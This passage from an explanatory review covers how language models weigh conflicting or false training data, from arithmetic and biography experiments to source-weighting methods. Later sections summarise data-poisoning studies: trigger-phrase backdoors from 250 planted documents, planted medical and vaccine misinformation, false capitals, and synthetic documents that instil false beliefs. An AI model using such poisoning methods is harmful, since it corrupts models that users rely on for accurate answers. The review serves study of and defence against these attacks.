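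Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. The false rule requires one more operation than the true one, since the model has to multiply and then add. Smaller models may have more trouble with the extra step, which would fit the decline in truth's advantage as the models grew, but nobody has tested this. So consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a falsehood will survive.

Contradictions between false rules did little by themselves to make the model favor correct answers. In one test, the false rules made sums one too high and differences two too low, so no consistent arithmetic could include both. Pair accuracy was still 49.0%. Each problem type had its own predictable error, and the model could learn both.

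When Krestnikov took problems with a coherent false rule and added steps that check the answer by another method, pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. This supports the idea that a model can reject a consistent falsehood if other text conflicts with it. The evidence is tentative, because Krestnikov didn't compute the summed share for this test.

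### Names swapped in Wikipedia

Mathematics is unusual because right answers follow from rules. To test ordinary text, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia and altered their names, dates and numbers. One version replaced each item with a random one of the same type. The other used fixed replacements, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text, then compared 2,000 pairs of new paragraphs.

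With fixed replacements, the models preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth. With random replacements, they preferred the original in about 70% of pairs, but this is weak evidence that they favored the truth. A model that only reproduced frequencies would prefer the original almost every time, because a typical paragraph had eight replaced items and therefore an enormous number of possible false versions.

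The summed share doesn't make the comparison work. Krestnikov tried it on paragraphs with only one replaceable item, which still had about 2,800 possible false versions. Even an 86-million-weight model trained on unaltered text gave the right version only 5.6% of the summed probability. The controlled evidence that truth beats random errors therefore comes only from mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial language models, which are far larger and learn from text with many competing accounts of the world.

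### Other tests of structured errors

Other researchers have found similar contrasts in arithmetic, although none of the following experiments repeats Krestnikov's comparison exactly. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a small model that learns to add short numbers and then trains on its own answers to longer sums. To find out which errors disrupt this training, the researchers replaced some answers with random numbers of the same length. In others, they changed the last three digits by one or deleted some of them, imitating the model's own mistakes. These structured errors did more harm than the random numbers.

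The theory that a network learns the most common answer may explain this. If each altered digit moves up or down by one with equal probability, the true digit stops being the most common once two-thirds of the answers are altered. If the altered answers are replaced with random numbers instead, the true digit stays the most common until every answer is random.

The model tolerated random replacements for up to 80% of the answers at one length of sum while it continued to train on mostly correct answers to shorter sums. Its own mistakes did more damage than random errors at a similar overall accuracy. When the starting model was relatively weak, training on more of its own answers also made the results worse. The theory predicts this for errors that follow a pattern.

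Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, fine-tuned a model with 410 million weights on step-by-step arithmetic and varied whether errors affected later steps. When they altered digits after the solution was complete, the later steps were still based on the right values, and the model learned addition perfectly even when every training example was corrupted and each digit had a 70% chance of changing. When they introduced errors during the calculation, later steps used the wrong values, and the model failed on every task once the error rate passed 50%.

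Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can ignore a local error because it can look back to other steps that are still correct. An error that carries forward removes this evidence. It also corrupts more of the text and can make solutions longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of consistency from the effect of greater damage. The errors still began at random, whereas a false rule makes the same mistake in every problem.

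*A Tale of Tails* (2024) trained a network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, then trained new networks on its answers, some of which were wrong. After a certain point in training, networks trained on correct answers kept learning to recognise new divisors, but those trained on the first network's answers did not, and more training on those answers couldn't teach them the skills the first network lacked.

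### How a model stores two versions of a fact

These experiments show which answer a model favours, but not what happens to the other answer. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied this with biographies of 2,000 fictional people. They wrote a second biography for half of these people, giving a different university or employer. They then continued training four pretrained models, with about 1.2 to 4 billion weights, on all the biographies.

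The models kept both versions. For people with conflicting biographies, the average probabilities were:

| Model | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| OPT-2.7B | 33.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 37.3% |

The near-even split matches the frequencies in the training text. No other fact in the biographies could show which university was correct, so these models had nothing to learn the correct answer from. In Krestnikov's experiments, by contrast, a model could in principle work out the right answer.

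The version a model gave as its top answer often depended on how the question was worded. Pham and colleagues asked about each person in five ways. In GPT-2 XL, each of the two versions was the top answer to at least one of the five questions for 49% of the people. In the other models, this was true for 65% to 69% of the people. A model that has stored both versions can therefore seem to have stored only one if it is asked a single question.

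To find where in the network the versions compete, Pham and colleagues read off each layer's prediction, as Du and colleagues did for memorised sums. They compared each model with a copy trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence rose steadily at about the same rate in both until layer 40. After that, it kept rising in the copy but fell in the model trained on conflicting biographies. The other three models also showed the conflict in their last few layers.

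Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answers by altering attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each question, they picked the 30 heads that contributed most to the version the model had not chosen and multiplied their output by five. This switched the answer to the other version in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, but in only 48% to 78% of cases when the conflict concerned real people and events, which the models had already learned a good deal about in pretraining.

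They found no single set of attention heads that settled conflicts in general. They suggest that a model retrieves the two versions by partly separate routes, and that the question determines which route is stronger. This remains a hypothesis because they intervened only on attention heads, not on the feed-forward layers, which earlier work has linked to factual recall.

The conflicting biographies were written in the same style, and nothing marked either version as more reliable. When *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gave conflicting versions different styles, models no longer treated them equally.

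## Can a learner work out which sources to believe?

The models trained on conflicting biographies had no basis for favoring either version. A learner could give more weight to the better sources if it had a measure of each one's accuracy. It rarely has the correct answers to check the sources against, but it can compare the sources' answers with one another.

### Estimating answers and accuracy in turn

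The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each source is right. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM).

Suppose annotators A, B and C label 100 photographs as "husky" or "wolf". A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 70% of the time, but nobody knows these rates. If their errors are independent and both animals are equally common, the labels should follow the pattern in the table below. The last two columns give the method's estimate, after one round, of the probability that the majority is right, followed by the true probability.

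| Labels | Photographs | After one round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 13 | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 21 | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 | 87.0% | 90.0% |

In the first round, the learner takes the majority vote as the provisional answer. A disagrees with it on 13 photographs, so A's estimated accuracy is 87%. B and C each disagree with it on 21, so theirs is 79%. On the 13 photographs where B and C outvote A, if the majority is right, A made a mistake and the other two did not, which has a probability of $0.13 \times 0.79 \times 0.79 = 0.081$. If A is right, the other two both made mistakes, which has a probability of $0.87 \times 0.21 \times 0.21 = 0.038$. The majority is therefore right about each of these photographs with probability $0.081/(0.081+0.038)$, or about 68%.

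The second round uses these probabilities instead of the majority vote. A's estimated accuracy falls slightly, to 85%, and the estimate for B and C falls to 74%. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at the true values of 90%, 70% and 70%. On the 13 disputed photographs, A's answer then has a 62% chance of being right, so the method chooses A's answer over the majority's without being told the correct label for any photograph.

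This example gives each annotator a single accuracy to keep the arithmetic short. The full method estimates a transition matrix for each annotator, because someone may recognise wolves well but huskies poorly.

### How much each vote should count

The same calculation gives the best way to weight votes. When a question has two equally likely answers and the sources' errors are independent, a source that is right with probability $p$ should have a weight of

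$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The answer with the larger total weight is the more probable one, so no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average. A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. A's vote outweighs the combined 1.69 of B and C. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

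Weighting also stops two weaker jurors from outvoting a better one. A juror who is right 90% of the time outweighs two who are each right 60% of the time, so the jury's accuracy stays at 90%.

If there are $K$ possible answers and a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, its weight becomes $\ln\frac{(K-1)p}{1-p}$. With ten classes, a source that is right only 20% of the time has a weight of 0.81, almost as much as a source that is right 70% of the time with two classes.

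The weights depend on the sources' accuracies, which the method has to estimate and which the labels alone don't determine. The counts in the table would fit equally well if every true answer were reversed, with A right 10% of the time and B and C right 30% of the time. To rule this out, the method has to assume that the sources are right more than half the time.

*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same ambiguity arises when a neural network learns from the labels. The method trains an image classifier and estimates each annotator's transition matrix at the same time, and infinitely many combinations of classifier and matrices fit the labels perfectly. Suppose an annotator is right 70% of the time on a two-class task. A perfect classifier fits the annotator's labels if the annotator's accuracy is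 estimated at 70%, but a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time fits them just as well if the estimate is 75%.

In this example, errors in the classifier make the annotator look better than they are. Tanno and colleagues prove that this holds generally if, on average over the annotators, each label is more likely for its own class than for any other. They therefore add a penalty that pushes the estimates of the annotators' accuracy as low as the labels allow, which leads to the correct solution. The method can work even when each image has only one label, because the classifier connects similar images. It assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of each other and that the mistakes don't depend on the individual image.

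### Modelling each doctor separately

Guan and colleagues, whose digit experiment showed how well a network can learn from labels with random errors, developed another approach for photographs of the retina. They had about 126,500 training images, which 54 doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Most of the doctors had graded only a small fraction of the images. Guan and colleagues gave the network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, plus one for all the others combined. They trained each output only on the images that its doctor or group had graded, whereas the usual approach is to train a network to predict the doctors' average opinion.

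They then learned how much weight to give each output. For each image, the network predicted the average grade given by the doctors who had seen it, using only its outputs for the doctors who had not. This method needs no additional labels, and it gives more weight to a doctor whose errors differ from everyone else's, because that doctor's output adds more to the average.

To test the networks, three retina specialists graded another 3,547 images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

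| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One output, trained on the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| One output, trained on answers estimated by an EM method | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, plain average | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |
| One output per doctor, weights that vary with the image | 20.63% |

The full method removed about one error in seven. Most of the gain came from modelling the doctors separately, and the weights added 1.28 points. Letting the weights vary with the image didn't help. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' similar abilities and working conditions.

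The EM method made almost no difference. One likely reason is that methods of this type estimate the answers from the labels alone and ignore the images, a weakness Tanno and colleagues point out. When few doctors have graded an image, these methods have few labels to compare.

None of these methods had access to the truth during training. The learned weights favour doctors whose predicted grades help to reproduce other doctors' grades. If most doctors overlooked the same sign of disease, a doctor who noticed it would probably receive a lower weight.

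### When unreliable sources agree

All these methods rely to some extent on agreement between sources as evidence of accuracy. This fails when unreliable sources make the same mistakes.

Suppose five annotators label photographs of huskies and wolves. A and B are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. C, D and E all look at the background instead of the animal, and call anything in snow a wolf. They always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. Since they are three of the five, their answer is always the majority answer, and the first round of EM estimates their accuracy at 100%. It estimates the accuracy of A and B at 58%, which is how often each agrees with the majority. The next round gives all the weight to C, D and E, and nothing changes after that.

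The final answers are right 60% of the time. Someone who knew that C, D and E amounted to a single source would give A and B a weight of 2.20 each and the other three a combined weight of 0.41, and would be right 91.8% of the time.

The mistake comes from assuming that the sources are independent. If independent sources made errors, they would sometimes make different ones, so three sources that never disagree appear to make none. More photographs labeled by the same sources would only reinforce the mistake. But 50 photographs with trusted labels would reveal it, because C, D and E would each get about 20 wrong, and A and B about five. Knowing which sources copy from others would also help, as it did for the flight-information websites.

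### Do language models group truthful authors together?

Web text doesn't identify the source of each claim with an annotator number, but its style and vocabulary give clues to its origin. Joshi and colleagues propose that language models use these clues to group authors. Authors who tend to be truthful share features, which the researchers call a truthful persona. A model that has learned to recognise this persona could answer a question truthfully even if most of the text on that subject is wrong.

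Part of their evidence is the TruthfulQA fine-tuning experiment described earlier. An automated judge found an even larger gain than the human judges did:

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers on 164 unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 74.4% |
| False answers from TruthfulQA | 9.8% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 24.4% |
| Search questions (MS MARCO) | 37.8% |

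The last two rows show that practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions had as much effect as fine-tuning on four-fifths, which suggests that it brought out something the model had already learned. Truthfulness also improved on categories of questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data. But part of the gain may come from learning to answer "no".

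Joshi and colleagues used invented arithmetic to test where such a persona might come from. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, so the true answer to "3 op 2" might be 5 and the false one 1. They trained small models from scratch on equations from seven simulated authors, or agents, and every equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. Three agents used all four operators. The other four agents used only three operators, and the researchers tested how the models would complete those agents' equations with the fourth.

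In one version, two of the first three agents were truthful about every operator and the third was untruthful about every operator. On the new, fourth operator, the model then gave true answers for an agent who had been truthful about the other three, and false answers for one who had been untruthful about them. In the other version, each of the first three agents was truthful about only two of the four operators, with little overlap between them, though the model had still seen true answers for every operator. It gave false answers for the most truthful of the four test agents, because the agent most similar to that one was wrong about the fourth operator.

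Like the models trained on conflicting biographies, these models retained information about both answers. A simple classifier could recover the true answer from the model's internal state more than 90% of the time, even when the equation came from an untruthful agent and the model was about to give the false answer.

The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn which authors belong together, but it doesn't show that a model can tell which group is truthful. Nothing in the equations marked addition as the true meaning of an operator, and swapping the words "true" and "false" in the researchers' notes would have left the training data unchanged. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity, and something outside the data has to resolve it. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the fine-tuning labels resolved it, and false labels moved the model to the other group just as effectively.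 Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the shared features may be superficial and only tend to accompany true statements.

### Learning more from a source that proved reliable

During training, a model might also learn more from a source's later statements if its earlier ones had been reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings. They then gave the model short definitions of which string stood for which person, for example that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which served as the names of two sources.

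In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model was trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the people they described. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so the answers about "xyz" would be true of a queen, while definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. In the second stage, the model was trained on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions about the people. The researchers then tested what it had learned about those people.

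The model answered more questions correctly when the new definition had the reliable tag. Ordinary training had therefore changed how much the model learned from later text, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning and describe the differences as "small but significant". The differences persisted across 20 runs with different random strings. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones, perhaps partly because the task requires facts about famous people that small models don't know. A small model trained from scratch on a simpler task with numbers showed a much weaker effect.

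The learned preference could override the evidence. In one variation, the tags were right 95% of the time about whether a definition fitted the answers. The model then relied more on misleading definitions with the reliable tag than on correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in the training data contradicted the misleading definitions.

When asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain. The gap between the two original tags may therefore come more from the model discounting the unreliable source than from it favouring the reliable one. When the model trained on all the data in a single stage, however, it did best on definitions with the reliable tag.

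Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of the questions they help answer, so that learning a new definition also improves the answers to related questions. They measured this alignment before the second stage. The effect also shrank with larger batches and almost vanished when each step used the whole dataset, although the model's overall performance also fell. They don't consider the explanation settled.

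In this experiment, a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training data. The researchers constructed the data so that these sources were also the accurate ones, but that may not be true on the web. They warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could support one another, making the sources that spread them look reliable.

### Style, spelling and agreement with the majority

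In *Formality is Favored*, Li and colleagues found evidence that models use agreement with the majority in this way. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, and the two sets appeared equally often but in different styles. The preference score is the share of test statements in which the model gave the first style's version a higher probability, so 50% means no preference:

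| Comparison | Preference for the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |

The preference for formal text is moderate and uneven. The preference for newspapers over novels was 80.1% for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. The average was almost the same when the test statements were written like a novel. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

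A newspaper style is a reasonable clue, because newspapers are usually more accurate about people's lives than novels. To find out how models come to use such clues, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers. For some people, they added neutral biographies and varied how many supported the first group's version. For others, the two groups contradicted each other and no other text supported either. When the added biographies were split equally, the model showed no preference between the groups. When most of them supported the first group, the model also preferred that group's version for the people with no added biographies.

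The model learned this even when the only difference between the sources was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. It can therefore pick up indirect signs of which sources agree with the majority.

The same procedure reversed the preference for newspapers. When nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels, the model came to prefer the novels' version of other facts. An equal split removed the preference. The experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't prove that models get their original preferences this way in pretraining. But they show that training can reproduce the main weakness of Dawid and Skene's method. A source gains influence by agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right, and then keeps that influence on new subjects.

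### Repetition can outweigh the source

Models also have to choose between sources in their prompts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing and credited each table to an invented source. They measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and 11 of the 13 favoured both over individuals and social media users.

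The researchers then gave the social media version additional support against the government version:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. Repeating the table had a large effect, while adding a second user to the same table had little. This is roughly the opposite of how the models should respond, because a second user's agreement adds some evidence if the two users are independent, while the same user repeating a claim adds none.

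Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and combined this with an instruction to consider the sources. In the comparison between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The models chose answers without writing out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

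Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found in *The SMeL Test* that reasoning helps models decide which sources to believe but doesn't solve the problem. They gave models a single untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, and asked a factual question that the document answered. The instructions said to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if necessary. Every model repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time. The same models could say which sources were more trustworthy when asked. They did much better when a trustworthy document contradicted the bad one, so they could take the source into account to some extent but didn't do so consistently.

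These two studies tested how models read a prompt, which may differ from how they learn from training text.

### Marking documents with their source

If models can learn which sources are useful, developers could help by labelling each training document with its source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this idea on synthetic data that was seven-eighths junk. The junk greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reversed much of this loss, even though the model was never told what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest starting each web document with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org.

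The useful documents in that experiment stood out because their facts appeared many times, while each piece of junk was different. The token therefore helped the model find knowledge worth storing, but it didn't help the model choose between a truth and an equally common falsehood.

Later work applied the idea to real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao et al., 2025) put web addresses in front of documents, which made training more efficient. Topic labels generated by another model worked about as well, so the benefit may come from grouping similar documents, whatever their reliability. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses helped a model predict text better after the same amount of training. Developers of large models have adopted similar methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes training examples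 that begin with their type, language, subject area and source.

Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, used tags that come closer to describing reliability. A small language model labelled each document by its kind of source, its kind of content and how long its information was likely to stay valid. An encyclopedia article might be academic reference material that never goes out of date. The researchers then continued training a model with 1.6 billion weights that had already learned from documents with web addresses. On TruthfulQA, the results were:

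| Model | No source in the prompt | Source description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with web addresses | 36.33% | 36.09% |
| Further trained with KoCo tags | 36.61% | 40.39% |

The tags made almost no difference unless the prompt described the kind of source to imitate, which the researchers had chosen to suit the test. With that description, the gain was nearly four points. The training seems to have taught the model to separate kinds of text, but a person still had to specify which kind to follow. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment, the model could separate groups of agents but could not identify the truthful group.

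Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, measured the effect of tags on competing answers more directly, though their tags gave place instead of reliability. The correct answer to "When does the school year start?" depends on the country, and a model trained on text from everywhere tends to give one dominant answer. They trained models on the same news articles with and without tags for the web address, country and continent. They then asked each question for two countries and checked whether the model's preference shifted towards the right answer for each. When the prompt named the place, training with tags helped a little, but the models still failed on most question pairs. A model with three billion weights succeeded on 24.1% of pairs when trained with tags and 21.4% when trained without them. With one billion weights, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

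An explicit warning in the training text doesn't reliably stop a model from learning a false claim either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on invented documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. When asked, the models easily recognised from this warning that the documents were untrustworthy. Training on the documents still made the models more likely to treat the claims as true, and the warnings weakened this effect only for the most implausible claims.

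## What do false documents added to the training data change?

The effect of a false claim depends on how many other training documents answer the same question. Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection of a million correctly name the capital of France, and 20 correctly give the boiling point of an obscure solvent. If someone adds 100 documents that name the same wrong capital, about 1% of the answers about the capital are wrong. If the 100 documents instead give the same wrong boiling point, 83% of the answers about the boiling point are wrong, although they make up only 0.01% of the collection. A model that returns the most common answer would get the capital right and the boiling point wrong.

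Averaging gives little protection against consistent errors on a narrow subject. A false story concentrates its errors on a few questions, whereas random label noise spreads them across every class and input. But a language model may already have learned the truth, along with related facts that conflict with the falsehood. The image networks in the noise experiments mostly had no such knowledge.

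False documents can get into training data in practice. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that text planted in public discussions on web pages can reach pretraining data, depending on how developers filter it.

### Number or share

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text.

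The trigger phrase probably appeared in few or no other documents, so gibberish would have followed it nearly every time, however much clean text the collection contained. That would explain why the result differs from the example of the capital, where true statements about France compete with false ones. A collection ten times as large would normally contain ten times as many true ones. Souly and colleagues studied triggered behaviour rather than beliefs, so we can't infer from their result how many documents it takes to change a model's answer about a well-known fact.

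### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical articles in The Pile. According to TechSpot, they targeted 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together were mentioned more than 14 million times in The Pile. When they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material in one of these fields, the resulting models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on medical topics they had left alone.

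When the researchers then reduced misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. This number means little without the error rate of a model trained on clean text. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes a more useful comparison from the study, in which replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

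The million tokens came from 2,000 false articles about vaccines. The 60 topics averaged over 230,000 mentions each, so if vaccines were typical, the false articles were a small minority of the text about them, and a modest increase in harmful answers is roughly what one would expect. But the false version of a particular claim could still have been the most common one if few genuine articles discussed it.

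The altered models did as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried. These tests cover medicine broadly, so a few false claims about vaccines would probably affect very few questions. Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt didn't remove the problem. A program that compared the models' answers with a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, according to NYU Langone, where members of the team work. Unlike averaging, this check uses information from outside the training text.

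### When the model already knows the answer

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied facts that models had already learned, such as the name of the rubber object in hockey. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 such subjects and varied how much of it was false:

| Share of the text that was false | Answers that gave the false version |
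|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version. Even when all the new text was false, the models didn't always give the false answer, which suggests that their earlier knowledge limited the effect somewhat. But answers about concrete, common facts, which the models presumably knew best, moved furthest towards the false version, while answers about specialised facts changed less. The changes also tended to come suddenly, after long periods in which a model's preference hardly moved.

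In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) provide a closer test of the majority rule. They continued training language models on statements about capitals, including false ones such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For the two smallest models, the training text also contained 465 true statements about each affected country. With 500 false statements per country, these models favoured the false capital in 54.5% of direct tests; with 1,000, they did so in 100%. The right capitals had surely appeared many times in the pretraining data, but on direct questions the models' answers followed the majority in the new text.

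### From answers to decisions

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They built a game in which a program has to find a country's capital among eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picks the city that best fits the replies. It can tolerate one wrong reply. The program's rule is fixed, so its choice can change only if the model's replies change.

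The table compares models trained on 1,000 false statements per country with models trained on true statements in the same positions:

| Model | Direct tests favouring the false capital | False capital chosen in the game, true → false training | Game accuracy, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
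| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but their choices in the game shifted towards it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. With 4,000 false statements per country, the shift was larger in all six models tested, but was at most 17.2 points.

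Most of the effect disappeared when the question took a different form from the training sentences. The number of options doesn't explain the gap, because the smallest model still picked the false capital 94.5% of the time when it had to choose directly among eight cities. The program's tolerance for error isn't the main reason either. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the same model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements.

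An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu also supports this reading. They asked three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B questions about a country's capital, such as which currency it uses. When the models gave only the answer, they named the false capital's currency or continent on one of 231 questions. When they had to name the capital first, they did so on 63 of the 231. Writing out the false capital led the models to use it in answers that it would otherwise rarely have affected.

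False statements could also change a model's decisions when it still answered the direct question correctly. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Its preference for the true capital had shrunk almost to zero, which a test that records only which capital the model prefers can't detect.

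Training on false documents also caused errors with no obvious connection to the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of the seven replies fit the true capital and others fit the false one, a third city may fit all seven best.

As with the medical models, a standard benchmark would have given little sign of the false training data. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower after training on a false capital than before. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on the true capital, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training rather than from the false content.

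### How deeply a model holds a false claim

Tian and Rizoiu repeated each false capital in only five sentence patterns. *Believe It or Not* used far more varied text, about 40,000 invented documents for each claim, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them together with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. On such tasks, the models usually acted on the false claim unless it was blatantly false.

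The variety of the documents probably explains part of the difference. When the researchers used the same number of documents but made them all paraphrases of a single text, the models did about as well on direct questions and much worse on indirect ones. The difference may also come partly from the models and claims, which were not the same as in the capitals game.

The researchers sorted 24 false claims by plausibility. For some of these claims and others like them, they also trained simple classifiers on the internal state of a smaller model, to see whether anything there separated the false claims from true statements:

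| Kind of claim | Example | Could the classifiers tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not for three of five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
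| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A model can represent a claim differently without rejecting it, so the last column is only indirect evidence of disbelief. The models' behaviour is more direct evidence. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The models maintained most claims in both tests, but abandoned the blatant errors easily. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also tested longer reasoning in Qwen3-32B, where it made almost no difference.

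The probability the original model assigned to a false answer predicted well how strongly the claim took hold, explaining roughly 60% of the variation on most measures. Plausible claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while blatant errors continued to take hold more strongly as more documents were added. Agreement among the documents mattered much more than the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them, which made little difference.

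Models resisted blatant errors here, while in Churina and colleagues' experiment the most familiar facts changed most. Resistance may depend less on how often a model has seen a fact than on how much else it has learned that depends on that fact. Calling a hockey puck a ball contradicts very little, but an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with most of what a model has learned about orbits. Neither study tested this explanation directly. In both studies, the new text contained little or nothing supporting the true facts when the share of false text was highest, which makes the resistance that did appear more notable.

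### The number goes and the story stays

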